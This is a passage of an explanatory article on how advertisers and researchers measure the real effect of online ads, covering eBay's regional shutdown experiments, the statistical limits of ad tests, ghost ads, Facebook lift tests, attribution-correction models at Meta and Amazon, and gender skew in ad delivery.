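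In a rival model, search engines have a stronger reason to be honest. *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) models search engines that also place ads on other publishers' sites and need those publishers to generate honest clicks. It finds that better filtering benefits the search engine as well as publishers and advertisers, and that undercounting fake clicks hurts the search engine. We can't tell from the models which incentive is stronger for a real search engine, because that depends on how many of its keywords have close competition and how well advertisers can estimate fraud.

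Advertisers can't easily check the filters either. A search engine that explained exactly how it detects fake clicks would also show fraudsters how to avoid detection. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggest that the industry may benefit from having a neutral third party audit the filters.

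## Experiments in which advertisers stopped their ads

An advertiser can measure the effect of its ads by turning them off for some people or places, even if it knows nothing about the software that buys them. The auction site eBay did this in 2012 and 2013, when it was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations. Its algorithms updated daily and automatically sent instructions to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, who ran the experiments from inside the company, describe them in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014).

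### Searches for eBay by name

Somebody who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine probably wants to go to eBay. The results page used to show an eBay ad directly above a free link to the same site, and eBay paid only if the person clicked the ad. In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads for searches containing its name on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines but kept buying them on Google for comparison.

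Clicks to eBay from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6%, but most of the drop was seasonal. After using the Google data to correct for the season, Blake and colleagues put the loss at 0.5% of all clicks. eBay therefore kept 99.5% of all clicks, paid and free, though they describe that figure as the share of lost traffic that free results recaptured. The loss equaled about 1.5% of the paid clicks, so free results replaced roughly 98.5% of them. The estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so eBay could have lost as much as 4% of all clicks, or about 12% of the paid ones.

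eBay repeated the test on Google in July, and total clicks from Google fell by 3%. This time it had no comparison group, and the Microsoft test had already produced a before-and-after figure ten times too high. The same weakness affects later cuts by Uber, Chase and Procter & Gamble, none of which assigned the cuts at random.

In January 2013 eBay stopped running ads on searches for its own name in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and measured sales instead of clicks. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) estimates that the effect of the ads was between −0.1% and −0.4% of sales, depending on the method. The standard errors are 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

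### Sixty days without ads in 68 regions

A person who searches for "used gibson les paul" wants a guitar and may not have thought of eBay, so an ad has a better chance of causing a sale. To test this, eBay used a Google feature that let advertisers set bids by region. It picked 133 of the 210 American television markets at random, then repeatedly drew groups of 68 from them, discarding any group whose past sales had not risen and fallen with those of the other 65. A coin flip decided which group would lose its ads. For 60 days, eBay stopped bidding in those 68 regions, about 30% of the country, on every keyword that didn't contain its own name. Discarding groups meant the selection was not purely random, but when Blake and colleagues used only the random first draw, they found an even smaller effect.

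eBay credited an ad with any purchase within 24 hours of a click on it. Credited sales in the 68 regions fell by more than 72%. Total sales hardly changed. The ads added an estimated 0.66% to sales, with a standard error of about 0.56 points, so the true effect may have been zero.

Blake and colleagues converted this into a return on investment. If β is the proportional effect of the ads on revenue, R is revenue with the ads on, and S is spending on them:

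return on investment = β/(1+β) × R/S − 1

R and S come from public sources because eBay kept its own figures secret. R, eBay's American revenue for 2012, was $2,881 million, and S, its spending on the ads, was $51 million. With β at 0.0066, the ads brought in about $19 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent. The table compares this return with the results of the regressions advertisers commonly used.

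| Method | Estimated return on investment |
|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, controlling for region and date | 1,632% (the paper's introduction gives "over 1,400%") |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval: −124% to −3%) |

The first regression implies that every dollar of advertising earned eBay almost $43. This estimate is too high because search engines charge advertisers per click, so an advertiser's spending automatically rises along with its sales on days and in regions where many people want to shop. Controlling for region and date removes only part of this pattern.

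We can be much surer that the regressions were wrong than that the ads lost money. The spending figure is extrapolated from one month's spending, which the press reported in 2010. If eBay spent less than $19 million, the ads paid for themselves, before subtracting any costs other than advertising. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) reports that an earlier draft of the eBay study estimated the return at −68%, with an interval that reached +16%.

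The groups also mixed somewhat. Google located people by where they searched, while eBay located them by delivery address, so some buyers in the "off" regions still saw ads. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that this pulls the estimated effect toward zero. If the 28% of credited sales that remained is a fair measure of the mixing, the true effect was about 0.9% of sales and the return about −49%, with break-even inside the interval. They argue that a second estimate, which also came to −63%, avoids the problem, but it relies on the same sales data by delivery address. With either return, the regressions overstated it by more than a thousand percentage points.

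### Which buyers the ads changed

The ads did work on some people. They increased the number of new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two things on eBay in the previous year. They also brought back people who had not bought anything for more than a year. They had almost no effect on people who had bought three or more times.

eBay spent most of the money on ads to these frequent buyers, because they also click the most. Even people who bought more than 50 things a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking on a search ad. They already knew eBay and would have gone there without the ad. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because an intention to buy on eBay produced both the click and the purchase. Xu and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern for a bidder that favours people with high conversion rates. Blake and colleagues found no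 consistent differences among 378 product categories or by local income, population or unemployment.

Even counting only incremental clicks would have been a misleading test of eBay's ads. For every 100 ad clicks eBay lost in the 68 regions, it gained only about 42 through free results, so most of the ad clicks were incremental. Researchers at Google had likewise found that 89% of paid clicks were incremental. However, a shopper may visit eBay from Google several times before buying once. Turning off the ads removed some of those visits but few of the purchases.

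The main objection to the experiment is that 60 days is too short. A new user who arrives through an ad may keep buying for years, and eBay's test counted only the first purchases. Blake and colleagues reply that most of the spending went to people who knew the site well and kept visiting without ads, so the ads could add little later. This reply is convincing for frequent buyers but less so for new ones. At the estimated return of 37 cents per dollar, the ads would have broken even if the customers they brought in eventually spent 2.7 times as much as they did during the test. Blake and colleagues did not calculate a new customer's lifetime value.

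### When rivals bid on the name

eBay is one of the best-known names on the internet, and it faced little competition for searches containing that name. A smaller company got a very different result. Goette, Coviello and Gneezy (2017), in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, ran a similar experiment with Edmunds.com, an American car-information site with about 700 employees. Between August and November 2015, Edmunds stopped advertising on searches for its name in 105 of the 210 television markets, which the researchers had chosen at random after balancing them by size.

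More than half of the paid traffic did not come back through free links. In the markets that had relied most on these ads, Edmunds lost about 72% of that traffic. The researchers' VoxEU column, *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, suggests that the missing visitors probably went to competitors that had bid on the word "Edmunds". The researchers did not track where people went, and they measured visits rather than income. eBay's experience with clicks and sales makes it risky to assume that Edmunds lost business in the same proportion.

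*Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) tested the role of competitors directly, with experiments on Bing that covered thousands of brands. When no competitor was advertising, a brand's ad on its own name increased its clicks by only 1% to 4%, with smaller increases for larger brands. When a brand faced competitors and chose not to advertise, the competitors took 18% to 42% of the clicks.

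The same ad can therefore be a waste of money or a bargain. Suppose 100 people search for a brand and 40 of them click on its ad. At 6 cents a click, a typical price for a brand's own name, the brand pays $2.40. With no competitor on the page, the ad brings in about 1.4 visitors who would not have come otherwise, at $1.71 each, more than twice the 80 cents that a click on an ordinary keyword typically costs. If a competitor would otherwise take the top position, the ad keeps about 15 visitors from leaving, at 16 cents each.

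These figures count all visitors equally, so they may overstate the value of the defensive ad. Simonov and Hill (2021), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, found that competitors on Bing took 6% to 15% of a brand's traffic when its ad was missing from the top position, but few of those visitors bought anything immediately. Some of them may have clicked the wrong link and gone back.

Blake and colleagues compare bidding on brand names to a prisoner's dilemma. Two competitors would both save money if neither did it, but each can gain by bidding on the other's name, and the search engine collects from both. In *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising*, Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues (2024) recorded the searches of 926 Americans from August to December 2020. They estimated that Google earned 28% to 36% of its search revenue from ads on searches containing a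 brand or site name. This includes ads bought by competitors as well as by the brand itself, so it is not an estimate of waste.

### How many people a test needs

eBay had an unusual advantage in running these tests, which was its size. Lewis and Rao examined 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms had run with Yahoo between 2007 and 2011, at a total cost of $2.8 million in ads. Most of the experiments reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and the advertisers could link ads to individual purchases. Even so, the typical 95% interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports the same problem.

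Ads are cheap and shopping is erratic. In a typical campaign from the study, the advertiser spends 14 cents per person over two weeks and keeps half of each sale as margin. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in 17.5 cents of margin per person, or 35 cents of sales. The average person spends $7 with the retailer in that time, but most people spend nothing and a few spend hundreds, so the standard deviation is $75. For two equal groups of N people each, the expected t-statistic is:

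t = √(N/2) × (effect on sales per person ÷ standard deviation)

With one million people in each group, t is √500,000 × (0.35 ÷ 75), or 3.3, and the test will almost always detect that the ads had an effect. With 100,000 in each group, t is only 1.04, and the test would miss the effect of this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

Detecting some effect is also easier than finding out whether the ads earned back their cost, which is what an advertiser needs to know. In this example, the ads break even at 28 cents of extra sales and earn a 25% return at 35 cents. The 7-cent difference is one-fifth of the difference between 35 cents and no effect. Detecting it takes 25 times as many people, because the required number grows with the square of the precision.

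| What the advertiser wants to tell apart | Gap in sales per person | People needed in total for t = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect at all | 35 cents | 2 million |
| A 25% return from breaking even | 7 cents | 50 million |
| A 5% return from breaking even | 1.4 cents | 1.25 billion |

Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where a successful campaign changes sales by a much larger percentage.

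Estimates made without an experiment are even less reliable, because advertisers deliberately aim their ads at people who are likely to spend more. If the people who saw the ads would have spent 5% more than the others anyway, a simple comparison would overstate the ads' effect by 35 cents per person, which is as large as the whole effect of a very good campaign. Adjusting for each person's past purchases helps, and it removed up to 40% of the variation in sales in these experiments, but removing even half of the variation improves precision only as much as doubling the number of people.

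Running the test longer often makes it less precise. Lewis and Rao show that an additional week reduces the t-statistic if the ads' effect in that week is less than about half their average effect so far. For example, if ads raise sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, adding a third week helps only if the effect that week is above 1.75%. This makes the objection about long-run effects hard to settle, because a small benefit that lasts for years could matter a great deal to an advertiser and still be undetectable in any test the advertiser could afford.

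### Why few firms copied eBay

Any company could test its ads on searches for its own name by pausing them for a few weeks through the search engine's ordinary bidding page, so cost doesn't explain why so few did. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) examines what happened after the *Harvard Business Review* wrote about eBay's results on 11 March 2013, followed soon after by the BBC and *The Economist*. The paper uses Bing's records from 2011 to 2015 to compare 395 firms that rarely saw competitors' ads on searches for their names, the group to which eBay's result was mainly relevant, with 145 that usually did.

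About 11% of those firms stopped advertising on their own names because of the news. In any given week, both before and after the news, about 2% of firms changed their advertising sharply enough to reveal its effect. Most of these changes were probably accidents, such as a budget running out, but they still produced usable data, and 72% of the 395 firms had at least one. Yet firms whose own data suggested that the ads did almost nothing were just as likely to keep buying them as firms whose data suggested a real benefit.

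Rao and Simonov's preferred explanation is a conflict of interest inside the firm. An experiment that could save the company millions may also prove that its marketing manager has wasted money for years and lead to a smaller budget for that manager. Lewis and Rao make a similar argument about a media buyer whose bonus depends on how profitable the boss believes the campaigns are. The buyer has a reason to report good results and omit bad ones, and noisy data make this easy because changing the control variables can produce a better result.

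Ads on a firm's own name can also make a search campaign look better in a report. Rao and Simonov give typical figures: a click costs 6 cents on the firm's name and 80 cents on other keywords, and people click on 45% of the ads on the firm's name and 6% of the others. If one search in ten is for the firm's name, including those ads lowers the average cost per click from 80 to 46 cents. The search campaign then looks much cheaper than other advertising, although the ads on other keywords have not improved.

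Outside advisers also benefit when clients spend more, so they have little reason to object. Blake and colleagues note that in 2013 Google told advertisers to calculate their return by subtracting the cost of its ads from the revenue from sales made through them. This calculation assumes that the ads caused every sale credited to them.

Rao and Simonov could see bids but not what people inside the firms knew or intended. The staff who bought the ads may not have read about eBay. Other firms may have kept advertising for a good reason, since some competitors start advertising on a brand's name as soon as the brand's own ad disappears. On average, competitors were 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a name when its owner did not, and firms that faced more of this threat reacted less to the news about eBay. But these explanations don't account for firms ignoring the results of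 their own sharp changes in advertising.

### Ghost ads

In experiments that randomise people instead of regions, the advertiser also has to know which people in the control group would have seen the ad. Most people in an experiment never visit a page where the ad would appear. The ad cannot affect these people, so including them adds noise to the comparison.

Suppose the 2 million people in the campaign with a t-statistic of 3.3 are scattered among 20 million whom the advertiser has assigned to two groups, and the other 18 million would not see the ad whichever group they were in. If the advertiser compares everyone in the two groups, the average effect falls from 35 cents to 3.5 cents. The t-statistic falls to 1.04, so the test on 20 million people is no more informative than the earlier test on 200,000.

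Comparing the people who saw the ad with the whole control group is misleading, because people who see ads spend more time online and differ in other ways. Advertisers used to solve this by buying placebo ads, often for a charity, showing them to the control group, and comparing the people who saw them with the people who saw the real ad. This meant paying for ads that sold nothing. The method can also fail when the delivery system selects people by how likely they are to respond, because a charity's ad and an ad for shoes attract clicks from different people.

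Ghost ads remove the need for a placebo. Garrett Johnson, Randall Lewis and Elisabeth Nubbemeyer developed the method in detail. It works as follows:

1. The platform assigns each person at random to the treatment or control group.
2. The advertiser's campaign competes for ad space in the same way for both groups.
3. When the campaign wins a space for somebody in the treatment group, the platform shows the ad.
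4. When it wins a space for somebody in the control group, the platform records a "ghost" impression and shows the ad that would have appeared if the advertiser had not taken part.
5. The advertiser compares the purchases of people who saw the ad with those of people who have a ghost impression.

The control group costs the advertiser nothing, and it sees what people would see without the campaign, including competitors' ads. Lewis and Rao, writing in 2013 when the technology was new, estimated that free control ads could double the size of an experiment for the same money. They added that this would help some advertisers learn whether their ads had any effect, but would rarely be enough to measure profit. Platforms have since run many randomised tests for their clients.

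Only the platform can conduct such a test, since it runs the auction and records the ghost impressions. The advertiser has to trust the platform, which sells the ads, to assign people and count the results correctly. A regional shutdown is less precise, but the advertiser can choose the regions itself and measure the outcome from its own sales records.

### Turning off a fully automated campaign

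The tests at eBay, at Edmunds and on Bing all predate Performance Max and Advantage+. We can't tell from their results whether these newer systems, which still optimize for credited conversions, waste more money on existing customers or less.

An advertiser can still turn off an automated campaign in some regions, but it has to reduce the budget proportionally. Otherwise the software may spend the leftover money in the remaining regions, and the experiment would then compare no ads with more ads than usual.

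Such a test measures the campaign as a whole, which is a disadvantage when one campaign covers search, video, email and maps. eBay could test ads on searches for its own name separately from ads on other searches, and the results differed. Suppose a Performance Max campaign spends $40,000 on ads on searches for the advertiser's name that cause no sales, and $60,000 on other ads that bring in $90,000 of margin. A regional test would show a 10% loss, and the advertiser might cancel the campaign even though the other ads earn a 50% return.

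A complete shutdown also measures the average return on all the spending, while most budget decisions are about spending a little more or a little less. At eBay, ads aimed only at new and lapsed buyers might have been profitable even though the programme as a whole probably was not. To measure the return on a small change in spending, an advertiser would have to compare several levels of spending in different regions. Lewis and Rao explain that this is harder than an on-off test because the difference in sales shrinks as the budgets get closer, while the noise stays the same.

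## Platform reports compared with randomised tests

Advertisers that don't want to switch off their ads in whole regions can ask a platform to run a randomised test instead. Researchers have collected hundreds of these tests from Facebook and used them to check how closely cheaper measures, including the platform's attribution figures, match the ads' actual effects.

### How Facebook tests an ad

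The working-paper version of *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes Facebook's holdout test, Conversion Lift. The test works much like the ghost-ad method and typically puts nine people in the test group for each one in the control group. When the campaign wins an auction for somebody in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead and loses the difference in price between the two ads, which is usually small because so many advertisers compete.

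Suppose an advertiser tests a campaign on 10 million people.

| | People | Conversions | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad | 6,750,000 | 86,400 | 1.28% |
| Test group, did not see the ad | 2,250,000 | 9,000 | 0.40% |
| Control group | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |

The test group as a whole converted at 1.06%, 0.06 percentage points more than the control group, so the ad caused 5,400 conversions. These all came from the 75% of the test group who saw the ad, so the effect on those people was 0.06 ÷ 0.75, or 0.08 points. Without the ad they would have converted at 1.20%, so the lift, the percentage increase in their conversions, was about 7%.

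An advertiser without a control group has only the first two rows. Comparing 1.28% with 0.40% suggests a lift of 220%.

### Why it is so hard to correct for targeting afterwards

Analysts often try to correct this comparison by matching people who saw the ad with similar people who did not. For this to work, they need data on everything that influenced both who saw the ad and who bought. To see an ad on Facebook, a person first has to visit during the campaign, and people who spend more time online also tend to buy more online. The ad then has to win an auction, in which Facebook uses its latest prediction of whether this person will convert. Finally, the person has to scroll far enough to reach the ad.

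Facebook doesn't keep a full record of this process. Gordon and colleagues had people's characteristics and interests only as of the Sunday before each experiment, and Facebook's predictions only as of the first auction the ad entered. If somebody starts looking for shoes on Wednesday, the prediction rises and the shoe ad wins more auctions for that person. In the data, the person still looks like others who weren't shopping for shoes and never saw the ad. To fix this, Facebook would have to store hundreds of data points for each of billions of auctions a day, and the researchers doubt Facebook could justify the cost.

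*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer, Bhargava and Chapsky, 2019) tried standard corrections on 15 large Facebook experiments and found that the corrections often missed the true effect. The published version of *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and over 5,000 features describing the users and campaigns. It estimated each lift from the test group alone and compared the estimate with the experiment's result.

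They used two methods, both with deep learning. Propensity score matching sorts people by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each band. Double machine learning adds a second model that predicts who will convert. It did better overall, with these results:

| Conversion | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
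| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a cart | 19% | 107 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 6% | 62 points |

The error is the absolute difference between the estimated lift and the experiment's lift, in percentage points. For example, if the experiment finds a lift of 28%, an estimate of 143% is off by 115 points. The table shows median errors, so half of the estimates were off by more. For purchases, the typical error was about ten times the typical lift.

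The trade press has described the results more mildly. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) compares the working paper's median estimate for early steps, 83%, with its median true lift, 29%. Comparing medians understates the problem because overestimates for some campaigns offset underestimates for others.

A fixed discount would not correct the estimates either, because they varied too widely. According to the working paper, among purchases and other final steps with a true lift of about 4%, the middle half of the estimates ranged from −62% to 41%. Double machine learning did help somewhat, coming closer to the truth in about four-fifths of cases than a simple comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't. Both methods had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers, who are less likely to buy without an ad.

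The experimental estimates are also uncertain, and only about 60% of the lifts for final steps were statistically distinguishable from zero. But in three-quarters of cases the standard error was about five points or less, far too small to explain errors of 60 or 100 points.

The data come from large American campaigns that started between November 2019 and March 2020 and whose advertisers had chosen to run a test. Meta has since had less information about purchases because of Apple's restrictions on tracking, so these corrections have probably not become easier.

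### Predicting the result of an experiment

The same researchers have had more success using experiments on some campaigns to predict the results that experiments on others would produce. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, treat each campaign as a single data point. They use the campaigns that had experiments to train a model that predicts the ads' incremental effect from figures a platform records for every campaign, such as its budget, the share of the audience that saw the ad, and the total and last-click conversions. They then apply the model to campaigns that had no control group.

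The simplest version is a straight line:

predicted conversion rate without the ads = θ₀ + θ₁ × conversion rate with the ads

The experiments supply both rates, which is enough to estimate θ₀ and θ₁. For a campaign without an experiment, the estimated effect is the actual conversion rate minus the predicted rate. The full version predicts incremental conversions per dollar using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

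The April 2026 version of the paper uses 839 Meta experiments from the same months as *Close Enough?*. Many of them compared several pairs of groups or measured several kinds of conversion, and the researchers count each combination as one test, for a total of 2,226. (The National Bureau of Economic Research has also issued the study as a working paper, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales*.) They measure accuracy on tests left out of the training data:

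R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

The model scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Last-click conversions within seven days, taken at face value, scored 0.19.

Yet last-click conversions were one of the model's most useful inputs. A version that used only the campaign's settings and total conversions scored 0.46, and adding last-click conversions raised the score to 0.85. The last-click figure was a third too high on average, but it ranked campaigns in nearly the right order. The overstatement also varied by industry, which the model can take into account. Last-click conversions were 2 times the number the ads caused for travel companies and 1.2 times for e-commerce companies.

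A made-up example shows how a measure can score badly and still be useful:

| Campaign | Conversions caused per $1,000 | Last-click conversions per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 12 |

The last-click figures have an R² of −6, far worse than guessing four conversions for every campaign. But they rank the three campaigns correctly, and once experiments show that they are double the true values, halving them gives exactly the right answer. Anyone could therefore probably get part of the real improvement from 0.19 to 0.88 by applying a suitable discount to last-click conversions.

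### When the wrong number gives the right decision

Many advertisers only need to know whether a campaign did well enough to repeat. Suppose the advertiser in the example repeats a campaign if it causes at least five conversions per $1,000. Only campaign C meets that threshold. Using the last-click figures, the advertiser would correctly repeat C and drop A but would wrongly repeat B. R² reflects the size of every error, but an error changes the decision only if it moves a campaign across the threshold.

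Gordon and colleagues compared decisions about whether to repeat a campaign, using a range of thresholds around the typical result in each industry. Decisions based on last-click conversions differed from those based on experiments in 12% to 20% of campaigns. With the new model, they differed in 8% to 12%. When the threshold for purchases and other final steps was exactly the typical result, the rates were about 19% for last-click conversions and 12% for the new model. Repeating every campaign would have been wrong half the time at that threshold, so even decisions based on last-click conversions were much more accurate.

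Decisions thus improve less than one would expect from the improvement in R². R² gives more weight to expensive campaigns, while the comparison of decisions counts all campaigns equally.

Most of the wrong decisions based on last-click conversions were to approve campaigns that had failed. These mistakes help the platform sell more ads. The model's mistakes were about evenly split between approving bad campaigns and rejecting good ones.

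### How quickly the predictions get worse

The model needs many experiments. Its R² was 0.37 when trained on 50 tests, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Few advertisers could run that many tests themselves, but a platform can combine the results from all its customers.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers applied the model to a kind of campaign that was missing from its training data.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in the training data | R² without them |
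|---|---|---|
| Campaigns by new advertisers | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Campaigns from 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Travel advertisers | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Small advertisers (only 55 tests) | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Campaigns aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |

All the experiments took place between 1 November 2019 and 1 March 2020, so the fall of 21 points between years means the model became much less accurate within a few months. Christmas shopping may explain some of this, but a platform that relied on old experiments for several years would be taking a considerable risk.

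The figure for new advertisers is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy than the 0.88 from the main analysis. In that analysis, a campaign's page views could be in the training data while its purchases were among the results to predict. The test on new advertisers rules this out by putting all of an advertiser's results in either the training data or the test data.

The model may also look more accurate than it is because its inputs and the measured effects came from the same people, so they shared some random noise. The researchers could not separate the two in their data, but they expect the problem to be small because the typical experiment covered 7.4 million people.

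The researchers also warn that the method may not work as well for search ads. People on Facebook are usually browsing, so a click followed by a purchase is fairly good evidence that the ad had an effect. Somebody who clicks on a search ad may already have decided to buy, as eBay's experiments showed. In the researchers' simulations, total conversions stopped being informative when campaigns with many sales that would have happened anyway tended to have small effects, because the two offset each other in the total.

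### Training bidders on the corrected measure

Amazon uses a version of this method, described in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025). The company maintains a database of hundreds of thousands of randomised experiments and uses it to decide how much weight to give each of several attribution rules.

In their example, the experiments imply a weight of 0.6 for last-touch attribution and 0.4 for a machine-learning model. A customer sees an ad for a brand, then an ad for a specific product, and buys. Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the product ad, while the machine-learning model gives 0.3 to the brand ad and 0.7 to the product ad. The combined credit is 0.12 (0.4 × 0.3) for the brand ad and 0.88 for the product ad.

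Amazon converts these credits into shares for its reports. An advertiser can use the shares to compare its ads with each other, but not to tell whether the ads were profitable. If one ad caused 10 sales and another caused 30, their shares would be 25% and 75%, and they would be the same if the ads had caused 100 and 300.

Amazon also uses the credits to train the software that optimises ads, so the corrected measure is now both a report and the proxy that the software is built to increase.

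A correction can be right on average without changing which people the bidding software chooses. Suppose experiments show that 90% of last-touch conversions in some type of campaign are incremental, so the platform counts each one as 0.9 of a conversion. Software that maximises this number will still rank people in the same order, because every value has been multiplied by 0.9. In Xu and colleagues' two-person example, it would still prefer the person who was likely to buy anyway.

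The correction can also become wrong as the bidder adapts. Suppose the bidder shifts towards loyal customers because they are cheap to reach, but only 20% of their conversions are incremental. If their conversions grow to half of the credited total, and the other half are still 90% incremental, the true average falls to 55% while the report still uses 90%. New experiments would reveal the change, and the platform could lower the factor to 0.55. But applying the same factor to everyone would still give the bidder no incentive to avoid loyal customers.

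To credit ads only with the sales they cause, the platform needs a correction that differs from person to person. Amazon's system partly does this, since one of its attribution models estimates the effect of each ad view by comparing sales with and without it. But the experiments measure the effect of whole campaigns, so they can't directly confirm the credit for a single view. Lewis and colleagues give no figures for the accuracy of these credits.

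Gordon and colleagues assume that the relationship between the recorded figures and the true effects stays the same, but optimisation could change it. Their data can't show whether it does, because the campaigns ran years before Meta offered a corrected measure as a target. They recommend that platforms continually run small background experiments, without telling advertisers, to keep the training data up to date. These experiments would need to include campaigns run by the new bidders.

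### Meta's one-click setting and Google's smaller tests

In 2025, Meta began offering advertisers a similar correction called Incremental Attribution. Meta's standard setting credits ads with purchases that follow within a window of one to seven days, as Social Media Today explains. An advertiser only has to turn on the new setting, and Meta's software estimates which conversions the ads caused and tries to get more of them.

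Meta produces these estimates without withholding ads from anyone. Fred Leach, a Meta vice president, says in AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* that the system learned from thousands of past campaigns. Gordon and colleagues describe the approach as similar to theirs, though Meta developed it independently.

Meta has published several estimates of the benefit. Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting* reports an average increase of more than 20% in incremental conversions, and AdExchanger gives 46% compared with ordinary campaigns. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that the latest model produced a 24% gain over standard attribution and that the product had reached an annual run-rate of several billion dollars within seven months.

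Li announced the 24% without saying whether Meta had counted the incremental conversions with holdout tests or with the model itself. The method matters because software that maximises a model's estimate will usually increase that estimate, even if the advertiser sells nothing more.

*We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, by the agency Seer Interactive, compared Meta's incremental figures with its standard ones for $1.05 million of spending in April 2025. Both sets of figures came from Meta, so the comparison shows how much the setting changes the report but not which figure is closer to the truth.

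In 2025 Google reduced the minimum budget for its holdout tests to about $5,000. At Lewis and Rao's typical cost of 14 cents per person, this pays for showing ads to about 36,000 people. With a control group of the same size, a campaign as profitable as the one in their example would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.6. Google therefore uses a Bayesian method, which combines the test's data with prior expectations and depends more on those expectations when the test is smaller.

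### Platforms that grade themselves

Advertisers already have to trust a platform to run its holdout tests properly. With Meta's and Amazon's products, the same company also trains the model that corrects the credit and runs the software that acts on it. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time under this arrangement, and Facebook disclosed in November 2020 that a bug had put wrong conversion figures into its test reports for about a year. (The researchers took their data from an earlier stage of the process, which the bug did not affect.)

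A platform also has a financial interest in the size of the correction. A target return ties spending to credited revenue, so halving the estimate of the revenue the ads caused would cut spending by at least half, unless the advertiser lowered the target or a budget was already limiting spending.

The researchers also have ties to the platforms. Moakler works at Meta, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer were formerly part-time employees of Facebook and now hold appointments at Amazon. Their results are unflattering to Facebook because they show that a common attribution measure overstates the effect of its ads by a third. But their conclusion that advertisers need experiments also favours the platforms, which run those experiments.

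An advertiser could check Meta's claim independently by running a regional test, with the incremental setting in some regions, the standard setting on an equal budget in others, and no ads in the rest. The difficulty is again statistical. If ads typically raise purchases by 6%, 24% more incremental conversions would raise them by 7.4%. Detecting the difference between the two settings takes about 17 times as many people as detecting that the ads work at all.

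## Experiments on how platforms choose who sees which ad

Holdout tests measure whether an ad changed what people did, but not why the platform's delivery system, which chooses who sees each ad, showed it to those people. Outside researchers have studied that choice by buying ads with neutral instructions and recording who saw them. Platforms can go further because they can change the system for a random subset of users and check whether the metrics they rely on still track the outcomes they want.

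### A careers ad that reached fewer women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show the ad to men and women over 18. They offered up to 20 cents a click, and later as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

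Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Men aged 35 to 44 got 45% more impressions than women of the same age. Women who saw the ad clicked on it at a rate of about 0.17%, compared with 0.13% for men, so a system based only on the likelihood of a click would have favoured women.

Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that advertising to women costs more. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men on average, and 10 to 12 cents more for women aged 25 to 44. Shops compete for women in this age group because they make many household purchases. In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely than men who did to put something in their cart.

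At 20 cents a click and the click rates above, a thousand impressions were worth 34 cents to the careers website if women saw them and 26 cents if men did. Suppose shops bid 40 cents per thousand impressions for women and 20 cents for men. The careers ad is then shown only to men, even though women click on it more often. Nobody intends to exclude women, and the software gets the website the cheapest clicks available.

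The website's own report would not have shown that the cause was the higher price of reaching women, because it covered only the auctions that the ad had won. The average price per click in those auctions was 12.1 cents for both sexes, but the ad had lost most of the auctions for the women who cost more to reach.

Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that their evidence on price is only suggestive, because they tested one ad and did not vary prices at random. They did rule out some other explanations. Women used Facebook at least as much as men, and a country's record on women's schooling and employment did not explain why the ad reached more men than women. Smaller American campaigns on Google, Twitter and Instagram also reached more men. On Instagram, only about 14% of impressions went to women, but men there also clicked more often, so price may not be the only cause.

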